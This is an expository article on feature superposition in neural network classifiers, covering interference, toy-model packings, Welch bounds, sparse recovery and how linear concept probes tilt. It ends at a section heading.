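# Feature Superposition and the Decision Boundaries of Neural Network Classifiers

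## Features, feature space and decision boundaries

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier, for example, assigns a photograph a label such as "beagle" or "teapot". A language model is also a classifier, but its list is much longer because it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The network turns each input into a list of numbers that represent properties relevant to the decision, such as fur, a floppy ear or a handle. Researchers call these properties features. Many networks seem to represent more features than they have numbers, which is possible only if the features overlap. This arrangement is called superposition.

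A classifier also divides the space of possible inputs by class, and its decision boundaries are the surfaces where the predicted class changes. Does representing more features than there are dimensions move those boundaries, or make them depend more on properties that should be irrelevant? Does it make their shape more complicated, or can they still be simple?

### From an input to a class

It helps to cut the network in two. Everything up to the last hidden layer is the encoder, which turns an input x into a vector h of m numbers, called activations. The output layer then holds, for each class c, a class vector w_c with m entries and a constant b_c, and it computes a score:

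z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot product w_c · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when h points in the same direction as w_c. A classifier with K classes computes K scores and predicts the class with the highest one. Most classifiers finish with a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same.

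The vectors h are in feature space, which has m dimensions. Every hidden layer has its own feature space, but the last hidden layer is a common choice, as in *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022). Input space contains the pixels or tokens and usually has far more dimensions. For example, ResNets, the image networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The encoder in the 18-layer version reduces these to 512.

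### Features as directions

There is no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding network might have found but chemists have not. The paper favours the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though it concedes that this definition is slightly circular. A looser definition is enough for studying decision boundaries, namely that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

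How does it represent them? The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a feature direction v_i, a fixed vector in feature space, and h is roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

h ≈ a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Here n is the number of features and a_i is the strength of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The word "linear" describes only this last step. Whether a photograph contains a floppy ear is a very non-linear function of its pixels, but the claim is that the encoder represents the result of that computation along one direction. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible partly because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

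The linear representation hypothesis is an approximation, and it fails for some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute. The result of a linear test also depends heavily on how the researcher words the feature. In a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves, a linear test for whether a piece was "black" or "white" was right only 62–75% of the time, while one for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

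If a flat surface in feature space separates inputs that have a property from inputs that lack it, that does not guarantee one consistent direction along which the property can be added or removed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore distinguishes separability from the existence of such a direction.

### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) illustrates how three dimensions can hold three features without overlap. A fourth feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition occurs when the number of features, n, is greater than m.

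The price shows up when something tries to read a feature back. A readout is any operation that recovers a feature or a class score from h, and it is linear if it is a dot product plus a constant. Take feature directions of length one and read feature j by projecting h onto v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + (the sum of a_i (v_i · v_j) over every other feature i)

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference, the error contributed by every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v_j.

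The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, so n is 3 and m is 2. Each feature is an arrow of length one from a common point, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, although the two absent features should read zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show what a non-linear readout can do. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors and leaves exactly the right answer. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the right features at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and h is zero, as it would be if no feature were active.

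The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The symbol s denotes the number of features active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) focuses on the regime with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues showed that small toy networks can learn such packings in training when features are sparse enough.

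Some definitions of superposition require more than having more features than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also require that some decoder can approximately recover the feature values from h, and Shi and colleagues do the same with an explicit error tolerance. This requirement is sensible because feature directions can outnumber dimensions even when nothing can recover the feature values, in which case the network has lost the features and is hardly representing them.

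Class vectors also differ from feature directions in function, since the encoder writes a feature along v_i and the output layer reads a class along w_c. The two can point in different directions, but in the small linear networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, the class vectors aligned with the directions along which the encoder wrote evidence for each class.

### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

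People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that some neurons must be polysemantic if there are more features than neurons. However, the presence of polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that there are more features than neurons.

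Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample. They start with two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, so interference is zero, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Mixed neurons can also arise by accident. According to *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, random starting weights sometimes give several features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

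The difference between polysemanticity and superposition matters for decision boundaries. Rotating feature space can change which neurons are polysemantic, but if the class vectors rotate with it, every score stays the same and no boundary in input space moves. Overlap changes the angles between feature directions, and no rotation can undo that. A list of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence about the shape of any boundary.

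### One boundary, two shapes

The decision boundary between classes c and d is the set of points where their scores tie for the highest. In feature space that condition reads

(w_c − w_d) · h + (b_c − b_d) = 0

This is the equation of a flat surface: a line if m is 2, a plane if m is 3, and a hyperplane if m is larger. The difference w_c − w_d is perpendicular to the surface and so determines its tilt, while the constants determine its position. The equation has this form however many classes there are and however much their vectors overlap, so the last-layer boundary between any two classes is flat whether or not the network is in superposition.

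A point's margin is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. For a point h in class c, the distance to the boundary with class d is the difference in scores, z_c − z_d, divided by the length of w_c − w_d, and the margin is the smallest such distance over all rival classes. Suppose the three spokes are the class vectors and the constants are zero. The plane then divides into three equal wedges, and a point at the tip of the first spoke lies about 0.87 from the nearest boundary. If the three class vectors were perpendicular, in three dimensions, the corresponding distance would be about 0.71. The crowded arrangement has the wider margin because its vectors point away from one another, so overlap does not necessarily bring boundaries closer.

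In input space, the same boundary is the set of inputs x that the encoder maps to tied scores. Because the encoder is non-linear, this surface is generally curved. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) analyses the curvature for networks with random weights. A linear classifier on the final layer has a flat boundary there, but the corresponding boundary in input space is curved. In networks whose layers push nearby inputs apart, some of its curvatures grow exponentially with depth. These networks were untrained, so the result shows what depth makes possible but doesn't establish how trained classifiers behave. *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an example of a network trained on simulated data. A curve divided the classes in the original space, while the boundary in the last layer nearly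 matched that of a linear support vector machine, which picks the flat boundary with the widest margin.

Curvature measures how fast a surface turns away from the plane that touches it at a point. Along a given direction, it is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle at that point, so a tight bend has high curvature and a flat surface has none. A surface in thousands of dimensions can bend sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another, so researchers report a list of values, the principal curvatures. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measure these in input space in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the input under study and negative where it bows away.

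Margins change between the two spaces as well. For a small change δ to the input, h moves by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at that input. To a first approximation the input-space distance to the boundary between c and d is therefore

(z_c − z_d) / ‖Jᵀ(w_c − w_d)‖

The numerator is still the gap in scores, but the denominator now includes the encoder's stretching. If the most effective unit step in pixels near some input moves h ten units towards the boundary, the wheel's margin of 0.87 shrinks to about 0.087 in input space. Such small margins make adversarial examples possible. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the prediction changes although the true class does not.

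A claim that a network's decision boundary is smooth, close or jagged is incomplete unless it specifies the space. The two spaces are easy to confuse because superposition occurs in feature space, while most boundary measurements are made in input space. Anyone who argues that crowding features together makes boundaries rough has to explain how the encoder introduces the roughness, since the output layer cannot make the boundary between two classes rough.

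### How common the condition is

Classifiers with more classes than dimensions are common. Stevinson and colleagues give two examples. ResNet-18 sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using an h of 512 numbers, or about two classes per dimension. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, scores a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, or about 31 classes per dimension. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives matching figures for the vocabulary and dimension.

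Some classifiers have more feature dimensions than classes. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer for 1,000 classes. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* treats this as the sensible default, which suits ResNet-50 and many small image classifiers but not ResNet-18 or large language models.

If K is greater than m and no class vector is zero, at least one pair of class vectors cannot be perpendicular. As Shi and colleagues note for feature directions in general, this does not show that every vector overlaps another, or that a readout can recover the values. For class vectors, however, anyone with the weights can measure the overlap directly. Stevinson and colleagues build their study on the output layer for this reason, since each row is a class vector with a known label, and the dot product of any two rows gives their overlap.

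No row of the weights is labeled with an inner feature such as "floppy ear", so researchers have to estimate each feature's direction from activations. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a wide one-layer network that learns to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of directions. In ResNet-50, the 1,000 class vectors could all be perpendicular in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, while the same space might still carry many thousands of overlapping features for fur, ears and handles. Counting the rows of the output layer would not reveal these features.

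## How features are packed into too few dimensions

When a network has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap, but which ones overlap, how strongly, and whether positively or negatively can vary. These details determine which false readings reach the output layer. They are easiest to study in a network small enough for researchers to read off every feature direction.

### The toy model

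Elhage and colleagues built such a network by inventing the features. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths instead of pixels. Each x_i is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a higher probability of zero means sparser features. The network compresses the list into m numbers,

h = Wx

and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

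W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction v_i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every v_i, which is the linear readout described earlier. The network then adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each reading and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, which represents how much the feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that distinguishes dog breeds. The toy network only stores and recovers features, without classifying anything, so any error comes from the packing.

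### Why the ReLU makes extra features worth storing

Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖v_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (v_j · v_i)²

where ‖v_i‖ is the length of v_i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second is the cost of interference. Suppose there are two features of importance 1 and only one dimension. If t is the sum of their squared lengths, the loss works out to 1 + (t − 1)². Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives t = 1 and a loss of 1. Storing both at full length gives a loss of 2, and no compromise gets below 1. If one feature is more important, the best choice is to keep that one. With more features and dimensions, the linear network likewise keeps the m most important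 features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are.

The ReLU removes much of the interference. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. The network's output for an absent feature j is then ReLU(v_j · v_i + b_j), which should be zero. It is zero if the two directions have a negative dot product, and a negative bias can make it zero if the dot product is slightly positive. Most of the remaining errors occur only when at least two features are active, which is rare when features are sparse. With five independent features that are each active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more are active on about 2%.

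Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit of storing two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The features are stored in opposite directions, so h = x_1 − x_2, and the network reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when h is zero and so are both readings. The expected squared error is 2p², whereas storing one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how sparse the features are.

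### From right angles to pentagons

When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the arrangement changed with sparsity. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, in which the two vectors point in opposite directions. At 90%, all five features formed a pentagon.

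In a regular pentagon, five vectors of length one sit 72 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees) and −0.809 with the two vectors farther away (the cosine of 144 degrees). If one feature is active at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but removing the two readings of 0.309 also requires a negative bias.

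A bias of −0.309 removes the false readings but also reduces the true one to 0.691. The network can compensate with longer vectors. At a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, the true reading is 1 again and the false ones are still zero. But weaker features lose a larger share of their value. A feature at half strength, for example, reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

To see how packing changes in a larger network, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of features per dimension as

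‖W‖² / m

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, so ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A represented feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one has a length of about 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. As sparsity rose, the ratio did not climb smoothly. It stayed near 1 for a while and then near 2, which is the value for antipodal pairs. The toy models' vulnerability to adversarial examples closely tracked the same ratio.

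The average hides a finer pattern. Elhage and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

D_i = ‖v_i‖² / Σ_j (v̂_i · v_j)²

Here v̂_i is v_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets a whole dimension. In the regular pentagon, each feature gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 2/5, of a dimension. In the trained networks, these fractions clustered at the values for a few regular shapes.

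| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Like the three spokes described earlier, tetrahedra and antipodal pairs have only negative overlaps, so they need no bias when a single feature is active. The networks often combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Features in the triangle don't interfere with features in the pair, which limits how many false readings can add up.

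*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that explains much of this regularity. The fractions D_i add up to at most m. When their sum equals m in the toy model, the features separate into perpendicular groups, and each group forms a tight frame, meaning that its vectors cover every direction of their subspace equally. All the shapes in the table are tight frames.

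Real networks are unlikely to contain such neat pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are at least partly peculiar to their model, and the cleanest ones appear when all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse. In one test, they varied how often one feature of the pentagon was active. As it became rarer, the other four vectors moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

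### The smallest possible overlap

How small can the overlaps be if the network arranges its features as well as possible? For n vectors of length one in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the Welch bound gives a limit:

max |v_i · v_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The maximum is over all pairs of different vectors. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) traces the result to Welch's study of the largest correlation within a set of unit vectors.

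Shi and colleagues sketch the proof. The dot products v_i · v_j form an n by n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n, which is also the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes). Because the vectors lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are non-zero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/m, the value reached when m eigenvalues each equal n/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

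For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound is √(80/1,980), or about 0.20. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions, it is √(488/511,488), or about 0.031. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, which is about 0.044 for 512 dimensions, so adding more features barely raises it.

A set of vectors meets the bound exactly only if it is an equiangular tight frame, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains. In such a frame, every pair of vectors overlaps by the same amount, ignoring signs. Three spokes in a plane qualify, because the bound is 1/2 and every dot product is −1/2. For five vectors in a plane the bound is 0.61, but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* notes that a real equiangular tight frame in m dimensions has at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors. That limit is three in a plane, so no five vectors there can reach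 0.61. The pentagon does achieve the smallest possible average squared overlap, 0.375.

### Why there is so much room

The bound is a minimum, so it doesn't show that a good packing exists. Random directions show that one does. In m dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m. Larger values quickly become improbable: the chance that it exceeds a tolerance ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). A set of N vectors has about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the tolerance is less than 1 as long as

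N < exp(mε²/4)

Some set of N vectors must then have no pair over the tolerance. With 512 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.3, N can be about 100,000. Doubling the dimensions to 1,024 squares this number, to about 10 billion. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space can therefore grow exponentially with its dimension. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1, however, the same argument guarantees more vectors than dimensions only when there are thousands of dimensions.

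Small overlaps between pairs can still add up when many features are active. Suppose feature j is absent and s other features are active at strength 1. The reading for feature j is then a sum of s dot products. If the directions are random, each dot product has mean zero and variance 1/m, and the variances add, so the typical interference is

√(s/m)

With 10 active features and 512 dimensions, the typical interference is √(10/512), or about 0.14. The overlaps have random signs, so they mostly cancel. If all ten overlaps had the typical size of 0.044 and the same sign, the interference would be 0.44.

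The total number of features, n, does not appear in the estimate, but it affects how often false readings occur. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve, the reading for an absent feature exceeds 0.5 about once in 6,000 cases. A network with 1,000 features would usually have no such false reading on a given input, whereas one with 100,000 would have about 17.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that 40 released matrices from language models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), all spread their features less evenly than the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions. They calculated the average squared interference for each matrix under the best linear readout and divided it by the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while the released matrices exceeded it by between 0.6%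 and 20%.

Training an SAE could by itself have caused the unevenness. To check this, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs that other researchers had trained with the same recipe on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. At all ten layers, the directions from the copy were within 0.7% of the minimum, while those from the trained model were farther from it. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model learned, although this comparison covers only one model.

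### When features occur together

Features are spread unevenly partly because they are correlated in real data. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photograph. When Elhage and colleagues made some features in their toy model always active together, training usually put those features at right angles. If there was too little room for that, training put them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into one direction. Features that were never active together tended to end up opposite each other, where the ReLU removes the interference.

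*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) argues that this picture is incomplete because it treats interference as noise. If features are correlated, interference can supply part of the right answer. For example, if two features always have the same strength a and are both stored in one dimension with v_1 = v_2 = 1/√2, the readout for feature 1 gets a/2 from feature 1 and a/2 as interference from feature 2. These add up to exactly a, with no ReLU or bias. More generally, if all the variation in the data fits in m dimensions, a linear network can arrange any number of features so that each one's own contribution and the interference add up to its correct value.

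Superposition can be linear or non-linear. A feature is in linear superposition if it overlaps others and a linear readout can still recover it to within a chosen error. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout can do so. Linear superposition needs smaller weights. Storing n features as vectors of length one makes ‖W‖² about n, while the best linear compression has ‖W‖² equal to m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours linear superposition, and so does a small m. In a purely linear solution, ‖W‖²/m equals 1 however many features the network recovers, because the vectors are shorter than length one, so this ratio can be a misleading measure of how many features are recovered.

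To test the idea on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues kept the toy network but replaced its invented features with words. They took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, ignoring order and repetition (a "bag of words"). Each word is a feature with a value of 0 or 1, so they knew the true features, and the correlations between them came from real text.

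With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words clustered, with sports terms near other sports terms and names near other names. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, and "Christmas" lay towards December. No two months had perpendicular directions, but a linear readout still explained 98% of their variance, so they were in linear superposition.

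The word "Beatles" shows how the two mechanisms can work together. The network hardly recovered it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised the network's output for "Beatles", and this interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false output. Using a lenient threshold, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition in one network with 800 dimensions.

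Words for which the readout explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning. The network had placed them near the right neighbours but could not distinguish them well, so a word's sensible position in a cluster does not mean that the network stores it accurately.

Correlations in the inputs also make the packing more similar from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small classifiers trained from different random starts, with 30 classes in 10 dimensions. The classifiers' patterns of class-vector overlap had a correlation of 0.17 with each other when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.88 when input correlations linked all the classes.

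The evidence from language models is less direct. Other researchers had already found clusters of related features and circles of months and days in large models. Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation for these patterns but did not measure the large models themselves. They instead trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text, and it developed both the clusters and the circle of months. Because this task closely resembled the bag-of-words task, the result is weak evidence about models that predict the next word.

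Circles can also form without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. No two numbers were correlated in the data, yet the network arranged them in circles because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. To attribute a circle in a language model to superposition, researchers would therefore also need to show that the features on it tend to occur together.

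## Where packed representations become ambiguous, and what this does to concept detectors

Interference distorts a reading, but the correct value may still be recoverable. In some cases it is not, because two different sets of features produce the same activation. The pentagon from the toy models has an example. Directions 2 and 5 lie on either side of direction 1, so if features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, their sideways parts cancel:

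v_2 + v_5 = 0.618 v_1

Feature 1 alone at strength 0.618 produces this same activation. No readout, however complicated, can distinguish the two cases, because it receives the same two numbers in both. An ambiguous region is a set of activations that several feature combinations could have produced. If those combinations require different answers, any detector must be wrong about at least one.

### When an activation determines its features

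If a is the list of strengths of all n features, then h = Wa. W has more columns than rows, so it has a null space, the set of lists that W maps to zero. This space has at least n − m dimensions, or three for the pentagon, and it includes (−0.618, 1, 0, 0, 1), which is the collision above. Adding a member of the null space to a leaves h unchanged, so infinitely many lists produce each activation unless something restricts a.

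Sparsity is such a restriction. Suppose two different lists, a and a′, each have at most s active features and give the same h. Then W(a − a′) = 0, and a − a′ has at most 2s non-zero entries, so some set of 2s feature directions is linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Conversely, the weights in any such dependence can be split into two different lists of at most s features that give the same h. Activations with at most s active features therefore all have unique explanations exactly when every set of 2s feature directions is linearly independent.

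This condition comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. It requires the spark of W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, to exceed 2s. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3, which is enough for one active feature but not for two. More than m directions in m dimensions are always dependent, so s can never exceed m/2. Random directions reach this limit, so 512 dimensions could in principle determine up to 256 active features.

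The spark condition allows any strengths, including negative ones, and tighter limits on the strengths remove some collisions. For example, if the pentagon's features can only be 0 or 1, the 32 possible combinations give 31 different activations. The only two combinations that still share an activation are the one with no active features and the one with all five active.

### From exact collisions to regions

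Real activations also contain noise, such as rounding errors and anything the features don't account for. If noise can move an activation by a distance of up to η, each combination of features covers a ball of radius η instead of a single point, and activations are ambiguous wherever two balls overlap. In the pentagon with on-off features, feature 1 alone gives v_1, while features 2 and 5 together give 0.618 v_1. These points are 0.382 apart, so their balls overlap once η exceeds 0.191.

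The spark can't detect such near misses. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires that

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Wa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every list a with at most 2s active features. Applied to the difference between two combinations, it shows that noise can confuse them only if their lists of strengths are less than 2η/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.19 and η = 0.1, that distance is about 0.22, so noise could blur a feature's strength slightly but could not hide a feature of strength 1. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain, random directions very probably have this property once m is a large enough multiple of s log(n/s). The spark itself is usually too hard to compute.

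Sparse inputs rarely fall in ambiguous regions because each collision requires a particular combination of active features. In the earlier example of five independent features, each active on 5% of inputs, feature 1 occurs alone 19 times as often as features 2 and 5 occur together without the others. A readout that always selects the interpretation with the fewest active features will seldom be wrong about this pair of cases. But the ratio falls if features 2 and 5 tend to occur together.

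### Linear readouts and sparse decoders

Even when only one sparse combination of features can explain an activation h, a simple readout may not find it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that h is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with h recovers each feature's strength, which requires many more dimensions than linear representation alone.

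Suppose a linear readout must be accurate to within ε for every combination of up to s features, with strengths between −1 and 1. It is enough for each overlap to be below ε/s, since s such overlaps add up to less than ε. The earlier argument about random directions guarantees a packing with tolerance ε/s once

m > 4s² ln(n)/ε²

The number of dimensions, m, grows with the square of s but only with the logarithm of n. Garg and colleagues prove that the square is nearly unavoidable, because at a fixed error m must be at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(n/s).

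Their proof has to cover readouts that don't point along the feature directions. With such readouts, two feature directions can overlap heavily without causing any error, as long as each is perpendicular to the other feature's readout vector. The proof first shows that if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/s. A theorem about graphs then implies many such pairs, so at least 2s others interfere with some feature. At least s of these shift its reading in the same direction, and activating them together produces an error larger than ε. A similar bound holds when the readout only has to decide whether a feature is on or off, so adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much.

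A sparse decoder instead searches for a short list of features that explains h. Basis pursuit, for example, considers every list a with Wa = h and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. With suitable directions, it recovers every combination of s features exactly when m is on the order of s log(n/s), which grows almost in proportion to s. A version that tolerates noise minimises

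½‖h − Wa‖² + λ Σ|a_i|

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small totals. An algorithm called FISTA does this by starting with every strength at zero. It then repeatedly adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error and shrinks them slightly, which sets small ones to zero. Once feature 1 explains part of h, that part stops counting as evidence for feature 1's neighbours. A single dot product cannot make this correction.

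Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. A sparse decoder would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. These figures are rough because the unknown constants in the two formulas are set to 1. In the paper's simulations, the constant for sparse decoding was about 2, which would raise the sparse decoder's requirement to about 1,840 dimensions.

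The estimate for linear readouts is also a worst case, covering feature combinations that may never occur. With random directions, the typical interference is √(s/m), so for most combinations m only has to grow in proportion to s. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) therefore treats linear decoding as finding a threshold that separates active features from inactive ones. Making activations larger doesn't make them easier to separate, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor.

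Sparse decoders cannot resolve exact collisions either. Given 0.618 v_1, basis pursuit returns feature 1 at strength 0.618, because the alternative, a combination of features 2 and 5, has a total strength of 2. This answer is wrong whenever features 2 and 5 were the real cause.

### How a probe tilts

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The probe's learned direction may not match the concept's feature direction, and the difference can matter when features appear in new combinations.

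Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and we train a probe for feature 1 on data in which feature 3 never occurs. Feature 2 interferes with a reading along v_1, so the best probe points perpendicular to v_2, 30 degrees away from v_1. The table compares this probe with a readout along v_1 when each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Reading along v_1 | Reading of the tilted probe |
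|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.866 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −0.866 |

The tilted probe is perfect on the training data because feature 2 has no effect on it at any strength. The readout along v_1 is less reliable there. For example, it falls to −0.1 when feature 1 has strength 0.4 and feature 2 has strength 1. But the tilted probe misses the concept when features 1 and 3 occur together, because its output is then 0, the same as for feature 2 alone. The activation is not ambiguous in this case, since a readout along v_1 with a threshold of 0.25 classifies all six rows correctly.

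This failure requires superposition. With a third dimension, v_3 could be perpendicular to both other directions, and feature 3 would not affect the probe.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse a similar case in which feature 3 occurs in training, but only with feature 2. Each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, v_1 is twice as long as the other directions, and the probe must detect whether feature 1 is above one half. A probe that is perfect on the training data still has to ignore feature 2, so it tilts as before. For directions 120 degrees apart, their formula gives an accuracy of 75% when features 1 and 3 occur together. The probe misses half of the cases it should detect and has no false positives. The training examples with feature 3 don't correct the tilt, because in those examples feature 3 only lowers readings that are already below the threshold.

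Errors would go the other way if the new feature overlapped positively with the probe. Constructive interference can also fail on new combinations of features. Suppose two features share one direction because they always had the same strength in training. If only one of them is now present, at strength a, both are read as a/2. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer lines up properly with the signal when correlations in new data differ from those in training.

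### Tests with known features

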